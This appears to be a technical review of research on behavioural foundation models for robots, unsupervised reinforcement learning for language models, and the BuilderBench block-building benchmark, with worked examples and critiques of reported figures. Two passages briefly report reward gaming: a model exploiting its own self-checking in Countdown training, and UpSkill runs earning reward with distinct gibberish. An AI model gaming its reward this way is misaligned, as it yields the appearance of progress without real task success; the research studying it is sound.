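On the real robot, one policy followed dances and walks, moved between poses, and sat, crouched or walked in response to rewards. People kicked it, shoved it and pulled it to the ground, and it got up and returned to its pose. These were demonstrations of selected tasks, without success rates, so they don't show how often the robot fails.

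Li and colleagues measured tracking error on the robot for six motions, all of them dancing, walking or marching. The average error was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in the simulator with random variation. This error is the length of a vector of 29 joint errors, so if all joints are equally far off, each one's error is the total divided by √29. That gives about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation, a gap of about 0.06 radians. Li and colleagues report a gap of only 0.0117 radians per joint, which is too low because it comes from dividing by 29 instead of √29. Starting from a random pose may account for part of the difference between robot and simulator.

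The researchers also adapted the robot by changing the code, without retraining its networks. They attached a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original code, it lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They tried many variations of the code in the simulator, kept the best ones and repeated the search around them. With the resulting code, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. This is still learning from a reward, since the researchers scored each code partly on whether the right foot stayed off the ground, but it adjusts only 256 numbers instead of millions.

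### P-BFM: adding sight

BFM-Zero can't see the ground. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the G1 a depth camera and trained it in simulation on flat and rough ground, stairs, slopes, platforms and boxes. The human recordings still showed only movement on flat ground.

B receives only the state of the body, not the terrain, so a given reward for walking forward has the same code on a staircase as on a flat floor. The policy also receives the camera images and learns to adapt its steps to the terrain. The researchers therefore don't need a recording of every movement on every kind of ground.

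The code was a poor way to tell the robot where to go. Given only the code, the robot gradually turned off course or stepped in place in front of an obstacle. Stepping in place involves much the same limb movements as walking. The researchers therefore gave the policy a target heading and speed as separate inputs, and trained it with rewards for matching them.

P-BFM was tested in simulation on 994 recordings that it hadn't trained on, over seven kinds of terrain. Its heading was off by 6.7 degrees on average, compared with 28.9 degrees for UFO, an FB controller without a camera, and 84.4 degrees for PMT, a motion-tracking controller that perceives terrain.

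In another test, the researchers pushed the simulated robot for a fifth of a second with a force of 50 to 200 newtons. The robot had 5 seconds to get back to within 30 degrees of the right heading and 0.5 metres per second of the right velocity, and had to stay within those limits until the end of the ten-second trial. P-BFM succeeded in 61.4% of 78,680 trials, UFO in 16.6% and PMT in 0.5%.

The comparison favours P-BFM, because success depends on heading and speed, and P-BFM receives explicit instructions for both. The comparison also doesn't test whether the robot can get up after a fall, since it can pass without being upright. PMT's result has little to do with the pushes. In a further test with equal numbers of walks, runs, dances, jumps, low movements and sports, PMT was already off target before the push in 99% of trials.

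The same further test shows which parts of P-BFM matter for recovery.

| Controller | Recovered within 5 seconds |
|---|---|
| P-BFM | 69.6% |
| P-BFM without camera | 66.0% |
| P-BFM without speed instruction | 52.3% |
| P-BFM without heading instruction | 45.4% |
| UFO | 28.4% |

The camera adds less than 4 points, while each of the two instructions adds more than 17, so most of the measured improvement comes from the part of the system trained with explicit rewards for following instructions. The camera may matter more for climbing stairs without a push, which this test doesn't measure separately.

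Wang and colleagues showed a real G1 walking up stairs, sitting and lying down on uneven surfaces, and performing dances and cartwheels on and around a raised platform. When someone kicked it next to a block, it lifted its leg over the block to regain its balance. As with BFM-Zero, they don't report how many attempts these demonstrations took, so the recovery rates in simulation can't be compared with a real-world rate.

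## Whether one representation can serve every reward

Meta Motivo handles many rewards using forward-backward (FB) representations. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), Touati and Ollivier proved that these representations give optimal behaviour for any reward under certain conditions. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that no finite code can meet those conditions in a continuous environment, and that the usual proof of convergence doesn't work for FB training.

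### The conditions behind the promise

The guarantee holds only if training achieves FB's two aims exactly for every code z. The policy must always pick the action with the highest F · z, and F · B, scaled by how often each state occurs in the data, must equal that policy's successor measure. F · z then equals the true value of every action, so no other policy can do better. Zheng and colleagues also let rewards depend on actions, so their successor measure counts later state-action pairs instead of later states.

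The need to match the successor measure exactly determines how long the codes must be. For a fixed policy, the successor measure is a table with a row for each state-action pair the agent might start from and a column for each pair it might visit later. Up to a constant factor, the table is

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

where P contains the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next. This table is always invertible, so none of its columns is a combination of the others. A table built from codes of d numbers has at most d such independent columns. An exact representation therefore needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs, which is 9 for three states with three actions each.

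One representation can serve every reward exactly in small problems, where each state-action pair can have its own coordinate. The code is then an uncompressed list of the reward for each pair. A robot with continuous states and actions has infinitely many pairs, so no finite code can be exact for every reward, however large the networks are.

### A reward that vanishes

A small example shows what a shorter code loses. Suppose four equally common states have the backward codes (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). A reward of +1 on the first state and −1 on the second gives

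z = ¼ [(1, 0) − (1, 0)] = (0, 0)

Every action then has an estimated value of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them. If the reward is +1 on the first state and −1 on the third, the code is (0.25, −0.25), and the agent can tell which pair of states to seek but still can't distinguish the first state from the second.

Zheng and colleagues prove that every code that is too short has rewards like this, and that the error in the estimated values can be arbitrarily large. A larger error doesn't necessarily mean worse behavior, though. Multiplying the reward in the example by 1,000 multiplies the true values by 1,000 while the estimates stay at 0, but the agent behaves no worse than before. The problem is that the agent can't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

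### Two networks that depend on each other

Even with long enough codes, training may not find the exact representation. For a fixed policy, each round of exact temporal-difference updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, ten rounds leave at most 35% of the original error. In FB, however, F determines the policy, and the policy determines the successor measure that F has to match, so each update also changes the target.

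The usual guarantee is that updates always shrink the gap between two sets of predictions. The proof that this fails uses a rotation. Suppose F is (2, 1) for one action and (1, 2) for another, and z is (1, 0). The scores are 2 and 1, so the policy picks the first action. Rotating both F vectors clockwise by 90 degrees gives (1, −2) and (2, −1). With the same z, the scores are now 1 and 2, so the policy picks the second action. Rotating B in the same way leaves every product F · B unchanged. Two pairs of networks can therefore make identical predictions but produce different policies, and so different targets for the next update. The gap between their predictions can then grow from zero, which the guarantee would rule out.

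This doesn't prove that FB training fails to converge. Zheng and colleagues leave that question open.

### Learning about the recorded behaviour only

In their remedy, one-step FB, F no longer takes a code as input, and the next action in the training target comes from the dataset instead of the policy being trained. F and B therefore learn the successor measure of a single policy, the one that collected the data, and the target no longer depends on what the agent learns. A reward still determines a code z, and the agent still picks the action with the highest F · z.

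The researchers first compared the methods in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the correct answers and give the codes all 9 numbers they needed. After 100,000 training steps, FB's error in the successor measure was about 0.04. One-step FB's errors fell to 0.0000001 or less within 40,000 steps, the basis for the paper's claim of errors 100,000 times smaller. FB also failed a simple consistency test. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, should change the estimated values predictably, but FB's estimates were slightly off. The errors persisted with other learning rates, network designs and training losses, and in a second environment with five states.

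The comparison favors one-step FB, though, because it fitted only one table for a policy that acts at random, while FB had to learn a different policy for every possible code. FB's policies were also close to optimal on average. The experiment is good evidence that FB doesn't reach the exact solution, but it doesn't show that its policies perform poorly.

### What one step of improvement misses

One-step FB no longer guarantees optimal behaviour. Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 4, or right to a junction with two doors, one worth 6 and the other worth 0. The agent in the recorded data chose doors at random, so one-step FB values going right at 3, and its policy goes left. The policy would choose the better door if it started at the junction, but its estimate for going right assumes a random choice there. A second round of improvement would raise the value of going right to 6,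 but that requires the successor measure of the improved policy, which one-step FB never learns.

Di Ventura and colleagues point out that an agent with only the successor measure of the policy recorded in its data isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, even if the data cover every state and action.

In practice, the sacrifice often reduces performance only slightly. Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on 10 domains, using exploratory data for the first four and OGBench data for the other six. They averaged each score over four or five tasks.

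| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return, up to 1,000) | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah (return, up to 1,000) | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped (return, up to 1,000) | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm (return, up to 250) | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large ant maze (% success) | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant maze with teleporters (% success) | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| One cube (% success) | 2 | 3 | 30 |
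| Scene (% success) | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| One cube, from images (% success) | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Scene, from images (% success) | 13 | 16 | 11 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 24%, but its results section reports 1.4 times FB's performance, which is the average of the ten ratios. Most of that larger gain comes from Quadruped and Jaco, and without them the average gain is about 18%. Several of the other differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

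One-step FB does poorly on the goal-reaching tasks with exact positions, where methods that learn distances to goals do better. Zheng and colleagues say this is probably because a reward for reaching one goal makes the code depend on the representation of a single state.

### Which rewards people ask for

Defenders of FB can argue that the vanishing reward is an artificial worst case and that practical models work on the rewards people try. Meta Motivo supports this, since its larger version reached 72% of the single-task agents' scores on reward tasks even though its 256-number codes can't represent every reward exactly.

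A short code represents many possible rewards badly. If a reward gave each of n equally common states an independent random number, a code of d numbers would preserve only about d/n of its variation. For 256 numbers and a million distinguishable states, that is about 0.03%. FB can still work because people don't choose rewards at random. They reward speed, height or posture, which vary smoothly over many states, so a short code can capture much of the pattern. A reward that depends on a fine distinction, such as which of two similar objects the agent picks up, is more likely to be represented badly. Meta Motivo's developers also chose the 45 rewards used to test it, so its average score is weak evidence of how well it handles rewards they didn't include.

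Longer codes didn't consistently improve one-step FB either when Zheng and colleagues tried lengths from 25 to 512. An experiment by Di Ventura and colleagues suggests why. In a four-room grid with 104 states, where they could calculate every error exactly, longer codes reduced the error from compressing FB's successor measure but increased the error from learning how behaviour changes with the code.

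### A simpler way to learn the features

If exactness is out of reach, designers have to choose which features a limited code should preserve. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RLDP, a method that chooses them without using the successor measure. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the lists for the next five states from the current list and the recorded actions.

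An encoder trained only for prediction could make the task trivial by giving every state the same features. In practice the features didn't become identical across states, but they grew more alike during training. RLDP therefore adds a penalty that keeps them varied. It then freezes the features, uses them as B, and trains F and the policy much as FB does.

Averaged over 16 tasks with exploratory data, RLDP scores 586, compared with 576 for FB and 580 for PSM, another established method. These differences mean little with only four training runs per method, but RLDP performs about as well as the other two with a simpler objective. An untrained encoder scores 170. RLDP was also competitive with more complex feature-learning methods on Meta Motivo's 45 humanoid rewards.

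The same experiments raise doubts about the size of one-step FB's advantage. Both studies tested FB on the same 12 tasks for three of the bodies.

| Average over four tasks | FB, Zheng and colleagues | One-step FB | FB, Jajoo and colleagues | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 764 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 377 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 554 | 613 |

Jajoo and colleagues used codes of 512 numbers instead of 50 and trained for longer, among other differences. Their version of FB scores almost twice as high as the 50-number version on Walker and more than twice as high on Quadruped. One-step FB still scores higher than their version on Quadruped, but it ties on Cheetah and does much worse on Walker. The circular dependence therefore doesn't prevent good results. RLDP also supports this, since its F and policy still depend on each other. Part of the reported gain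 from one-step FB may come from comparing it with a weak version of FB.

### Finding a better code for the reward

Some poor results may come from the choice of code rather than from the representation. Many models choose the code by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error between the true reward and the reward the features can express. FB's averaging formula is effectively equivalent. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that least squares can put rewards in the wrong order.

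Suppose a robot's features can express only rewards that change linearly along a corridor. The data contain 50 records from the near end, with a reward of 0.5, 49 from the middle, with a reward of 0.3, and one from the far end, with a reward of 1. Least squares estimates the rewards as 0.48, 0.33 and 0.18, respectively. These estimates are close for 99 of the 100 records, but the far end, which has the highest reward, gets the lowest estimate.

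Tu and colleagues prove that the loss from following an inaccurate reward is at most

(total difference in state visits) × (largest error in the reward)

where the first term compares the chosen policy with the best one. A distorted reward does no harm if it leads to the same behaviour. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares code and adjusts it to raise the estimated rewards of high-reward states above those of the others, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. In the corridor, this would tilt the line towards the far end. It assumes that rewards with a similar ranking lead to similar behaviour, which the researchers describe as an observation and not a guarantee.

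BLS improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks and 18 of 20 standard control tasks without retraining any networks. In OGBench's large ant maze, it raised the success rate with FB's features from 52% to 64%, though results on some other datasets got worse. These gains show that a representation can contain better policies than the usual formula finds. But BLS can't recover the vanishing reward, because every code gives the same reward to two states that have the same features.

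### Objectives that no single reward expresses

Touati and Ollivier's guarantee also covers only objectives that add up rewards over time. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and should use both equally often. Always choosing one action is optimal if the reward favours it, and every mixture is optimal if the reward favours neither, so no reward makes an even split the only optimal policy. FB usually learns policies that always take the same action in the same state, so it may have no policy that uses both actions equally often.

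*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends FB to objectives that depend on the whole pattern of states an agent visits and actions it takes. These "general utilities" include exploring evenly, matching another agent's behaviour and respecting a limit on how often something happens. Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness during training, and the length of the code controls how much weight the bonus has. The policy is uniformly random when the length is 0 and nearly deterministic when it is close to 1.

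No formula turns a general utility into a code, so Bagatella and colleagues search for a suitable code. In a simple test where the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there, they drew 1,024 random codes, predicted where each code's policy would go, and kept the code whose prediction best met the objective. With the same prediction model for both methods, Soft FB scored 0.90 on even exploration and FB scored 0.37. On an objective with a constraint, Soft FB averaged 0.65 and FB scored 0, but Soft FB's three training runs varied widely. On an ordinary reward, both scored 0.99.

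Soft FB also matched or exceeded FB on standard control tasks when the policies were only slightly random. In theory, it can come arbitrarily close to the best policy for any smooth objective of this kind. That guarantee again requires infinitely long codes, so Soft FB handles a wider range of objectives but still has the problem of compression.

### Small, narrow or noisy data

Most of these tests use broad exploratory data, which is rarely available for real machines. Jeen's thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studied FB with poorer data. FB overestimates the value of actions missing from the data, a common problem in offline learning. As the dataset got smaller or less varied, FB's predicted values rose while its actual returns stayed low.

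In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data and asked the agent to reach two goals, both reachable without moving left. FB reached neither. A conservative version of FB, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data, reached both. Across standard tasks, its advantage over FB grew as the dataset shrank.

RLDP avoids some of this problem because it learns its features only from recorded actions. It outperformed the other methods on five of six tasks with narrow data, even though Jajoo and colleagues penalised every method's policy for straying from the recorded behaviour. One-step FB also avoids unrecorded actions in its training targets, but it makes only one step of improvement, so its performance depends on how well the recorded agent behaved. Both it and FB performed worse when Zheng and colleagues trained them on OGBench's very noisy "explore" data.

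Incomplete observations cause different errors depending on which network receives them. When Jeen added noise to the states, noise in B's input caused FB to misidentify the task, while noise in the inputs to F and the policy caused it to misidentify the current state. Giving the networks a memory of recent observations and actions reduced both kinds of error. Further training helped less. Models pretrained on a small random dataset and then fine-tuned on much better data did no better than models trained on the better data from scratch.

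## Language models trained on their own agreement or confidence

Language models usually learn to reason by reinforcement learning on questions with an answer key. The model writes several responses to a maths problem, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the correct responses more likely. Unsupervised methods have no answer key, so they base the reward on agreement among the model's own responses or on its confidence, meaning how strongly its probabilities favour particular tokens.

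Even without rewards, a robot in a simulator gets new information from outside, because the simulator shows what each action leads to. A language model solving a maths problem only adds tokens to its own text, and gets no outside feedback when a step is wrong. But pretraining on human writing has already taught it a lot of mathematics. It often gets a problem right on some attempts, and the reward only has to favour the right answer.

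### Rewards from voting and confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which replaces the answer key with a vote. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the reward is

r = 1 if the response gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

If 30 of 64 responses give the answer 12, 20 give 15, and the other 14 each give a different answer, the responses that give 12 score 1, even though they are fewer than half.

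The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

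Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions, without the answers, so these gains partly reflect training on those questions. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on.

Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards confidence instead. Its reward, called self-certainty, is

r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

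where T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ is the model's probabilities for the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 maths problems with different rewards. These are its percentage scores on two maths and two coding benchmarks.

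| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In maths, models trained on the vote did about as well as those trained on the answer key, and models trained on self-certainty did slightly worse. The self-certainty models did best at coding, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to rewarding the whole response instead of only its final answer.

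### How the rewards sharpen existing preferences

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards do the same thing: they sharpen the model's initial distribution, making its likeliest answers even likelier. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The argument starts from a common training objective, which maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the reward stays fixed, the best new model has a known form:

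new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose the reward r is the logarithm of the response's own probability, p, and β is 1. Then exp(r / β) equals p, so training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one answer 60% probability and another 40%, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. Two more rounds raise the first answer to 84% and then 96%. This helps if the first answer is right but entrenches the error if it is wrong, because the calculation doesn't take correctness into account.

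Majority voting has a similar effect. The winning answer gets a reward of 1, so each round multiplies its odds by exp(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 60% rises to 80% after one round and 92% after two. He et al. prove that the probability approaches 100% if the most common answer never changes and every update makes progress. In a check on four problems, the winning answer's share started at 7–15% and passed 98% within 50 steps.

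The proof covers only majority voting. Most of the other rewards have a proof sketch, but self-certainty needs a separate argument because a more likely response doesn't always score higher. The main experiments leave out the penalty, so the formulas indicate the direction of training better than its speed.

An experiment by He and colleagues supports the idea that confidence rewards mostly strengthen preferences a model already has. They used a confidence reward to train a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 maths problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

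### When training collapses

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or exceeded training with the answer key. Later, the model's responses agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell.

The researchers tried five rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of responses per question. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

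Different rewards fail in different ways. One method rewards the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003, so the model learns to write very short responses. Rewards that average confidence over tokens avoid this bias toward short responses, but two of them led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly.

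The number of questions also affects whether training collapses. Over 600 training steps each, models trained on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Training on the 40 questions of a maths competition also worked without collapse. He and colleagues therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of questions, and suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally.

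### Why accuracy falls

Sharpening can explain why improvement stops, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy falls. Suppose the most common answer is right for six out of ten questions. If training only strengthened those answers, accuracy would approach 60% and stay there. For accuracy to then fall below 60%, the most common answer must change from right to wrong on some questions, which the proof assumes doesn't happen.

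*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority answers declined steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable. This is good evidence that wrong labels drive the collapse, but removing them isn't a practical remedy because identifying them requires an answer key.

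Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for why more questions make this worse. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect one question, while others push all its answers in the same direction, for example towards a favourite number. With N questions, a parameter specific to one question gets only 1/N of the training signal, but a shared parameter gets all of it. As N grows, the individual answers take longer to settle, which gives the shared push more time to overwhelm them. In a simplified model, collapse begins at about

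N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

questions, where λ is the strength of the shared push, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts it, and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. Halving λ therefore roughly quadruples the number of questions a model can train on safely.

Ding tested this on a small Transformer that had to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version designed to cancel the shared push never collapsed, and adding the push back made it collapse. A bonus for varied answers stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance. These experiments show that a shared push can cause collapse, but not that it is the main cause in large language models. Even for the small network, predictions made before training were right only 71% of the time.

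### How firm the ceiling is

He and colleagues conclude that what the model already knows limits these rewards. But an appendix to their paper shows that a trained model can exceed the accuracy of its initial majority vote. A vote over 1,024 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After the model was trained on its own votes, its single responses were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. The appendix gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores match those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.

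A model can beat its initial majority vote because learning from one question affects its answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions for which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on two other sets of problems. It received too few correct answers to explain this improvement, so it may have learned something more general, such as how to present an answer. The researchers cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the right output format.

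Later results mostly support the view that success depends on the model's earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions. Majority voting gave lasting gains only for Qwen models with extra maths pretraining. A general Qwen model improved on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, although it had been one of the most stable rewards in He and colleagues' experiments.

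Rahman and colleagues also found that majority voting didn't help Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whereas Zuo and colleagues had raised its MATH-500 score from 43.9% to 61.6%. One likely reason is that Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the test questions, which may improve a model's answers to those questions without making it much better at maths in general.

Further training beforehand can raise this limit. After Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of the same Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning, it learned well from majority voting. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. The improvement depended on a large amount of material from outside the model, including verified solutions.

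### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

He and colleagues also use the timing of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with an answer key. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses for which the vote and the answer key give the same reward, so a value below 1% means almost all responses agree on wrong answers.

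Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training. The timing of collapse predicted these gains better than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Testing all seven models with settings that speed up collapse took 662 steps and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them with the answer key.

The correlation is based on only seven models, and their collapse steps form two clusters, at 14–22 and 112–195, so it may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models. Larger models also collapsed sooner than smaller ones in both families where the researchers compared sizes, which fits poorly with treating early collapse as a sign of a poor starting model.

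The training needs no correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy does, contrary to the paper's description of the measure. Someone without an answer key would have to detect the collapse in another way.

### Checks outside the model's confidence

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a majority label into random variation from having few responses and a bias in what the model tends to answer. More responses reduce the random variation, but the bias generally can't be identified without outside information. The paper's method makes smaller updates when the vote is unreliable, and it matches or beats the strongest existing voting method in 24 of 30 settings. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly rewards an answer only when the agreement is strong. Neither method can correct a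 mistake that the model makes consistently.

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from external checks, which work when a solution is easier to check than to find. A computer can run a program's tests, check a formal proof or test a proposed integral numerically, and these checks stay just as reliable as the model changes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to voting, using an outside tool to correct popular but false answers.

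For a first test, He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote solutions and then judged its own solutions using a prompt that listed the rules. Both models reached higher accuracy than when trained with a confidence reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered to above 50%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

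This is only partial evidence for external checks, because the checker was the same model. It could make mistakes that a calculator would not, and its judgements depended on the wording of the prompt. The base 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. The experiment still suggests that asking a model to check specific rules gives a better signal than measuring its confidence, at least on a puzzle where checking is easy.

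### UpSkill: rewarding different responses

Sharpening also makes a model's responses more alike, which is a disadvantage when the model can try several times. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. If all five attempts are the same, the chance of any success stays at 50%.

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, address this by adapting mutual-information skill learning from robots to language models. They put a label such as "Strategy 3" before the question and reward the model for responses that are typical of that label:

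r = Σₜ log [ p(yₜ | question, z, earlier tokens) / average of the same probability over all labels ]

Here z is the label and yₜ is the token at position t. If a token has a probability of 50% under the chosen label and 10% under each of four others, the average over the five labels is 18%, and the token's reward is log(0.50 / 0.18) = 1.02. The reward is zero for a token that is equally likely under all five labels.

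Shah and colleagues usually combine this with a reward for correct answers, but they also tested it alone. The table shows the percentage of 500 school maths problems for which at least one of five responses was correct.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.0 | 90.4 | 70.4 |
| Correctness | 89.8 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| Correctness and distinctiveness | 93.0 | 94.0 | 60.6 |
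| Distinctiveness only | 91.2 | 91.2 | 62.0 |
| Distinctiveness, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 90.0 | 92.8 | 71.2 |

Without an answer key, Qwen gained 5.2 percentage points, but Llama gained only 0.8 points, or four problems. Both runs later became unstable, so these scores come from earlier checkpoints, at step 800 for Qwen and step 200 for Llama. The smallest model got worse unless the researchers added the penalty. The two rows that include correctness show the best of several settings, chosen by their scores on these same problems, so those results are probably somewhat inflated.

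The labels produce different strategies in a simple arithmetic puzzle, where the model has to combine two digits to make a third. Some labels, for example, led it to try mostly division, and others led it to try different operations. With the distinctiveness reward, at least one of five attempts succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% without it, but the success rate of single attempts fell from 79.3% to 39.0%.

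On word problems, many of the differences between labels were only in style. One Llama model gave step-by-step solutions under one label, long-winded ones under another and chaotic ones under a third. A Qwen model answered in Spanish or Chinese under some labels. Changing the language makes a label easy to recognise without changing the solution method, much like the robot skills that differ by only a centimetre. In failed runs, the model earned the reward by producing a different kind of gibberish for each label. Shah and colleagues also tried rewarding differences in meaning instead of wording, but training became unstable.

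## BuilderBench: learning to build unfamiliar block structures

Princeton University's *BuilderBench*, a benchmark released in October 2025 and later enlarged, tests whether agents can learn from the feedback they get when a badly built structure falls over. A language model that trains on agreement among its own answers gets no such outside feedback when a step is wrong. In BuilderBench, the agent controls a simulated robot gripper, receives a target structure made of cubes, and has to work out how to build it.

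Unlike OGBench's cube tasks, BuilderBench supplies no recordings of the moves an agent needs, and many of its structures can't be built by repeating familiar moves. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach argue that there are too many possible structures to teach an agent every skill beforehand, so it will always have to experiment.

### The tasks and the T-block

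The first version of BuilderBench had 42 tasks. The current version has about 50 tasks, and the largest uses 50 cubes. A task specifies where the centre of each cube should end up but not which way the cube should face, and the finished structure has to be stable. In some tasks, the gripper itself has to hold cubes in the air.

The developers classify 23 tasks as easy because a program could solve them by chaining pick-and-place moves. By that standard, a stack of ten cubes is not much harder than a stack of two. The other 27 tasks are hard and may need counterweights, temporary supports or an arrangement that isn't obvious. The developers solved most of the tasks by hand with the same controls as the agent, but they included a few structures they couldn't build.

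The T-block has one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top, all with sides of 4 centimetres. A cube stays up only if its centre is above the area that supports it. The two top cubes touch, so each has its centre 2 centimetres from the middle of the base. If the base faces the same way as the top cubes, its edges are also 2 centimetres from its middle, so each top cube balances exactly on an edge and the slightest knock tips it off.

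The solution is to turn the base by 45 degrees, so that two of its corners point outwards under the top cubes. The diagonal of the base is 4 × √2 = 5.66 centimetres, so each corner is 2.83 centimetres from the middle. The centres of the top cubes are then 0.83 centimetres inside the corners, and the T stands. The target does not indicate this solution, because it leaves out rotation and turning the base moves no cube closer to its target position.

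### Agents trained from scratch

The developers first checked whether standard reinforcement learning could solve the tasks when trained on them directly with a reward. To save computing time, they simulated only the gripper, not the rest of the arm. They ran seven algorithms on tasks with up to four cubes, including soft actor-critic, contrastive reinforcement learning, the curiosity method RND, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns only from its latest experience.

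The reward first pairs cubes with target positions so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each cube then earns

r = 1 − tanh(d)

where d is its distance from its target, so a cube in the right place earns 1. A cube counts as placed if it is within 2 centimetres. In the T-block, this reward favours the obvious mistake. Moving a top cube towards its target pays immediately, whereas turning the base pays nothing until the agent finds that the top cubes no longer fall.

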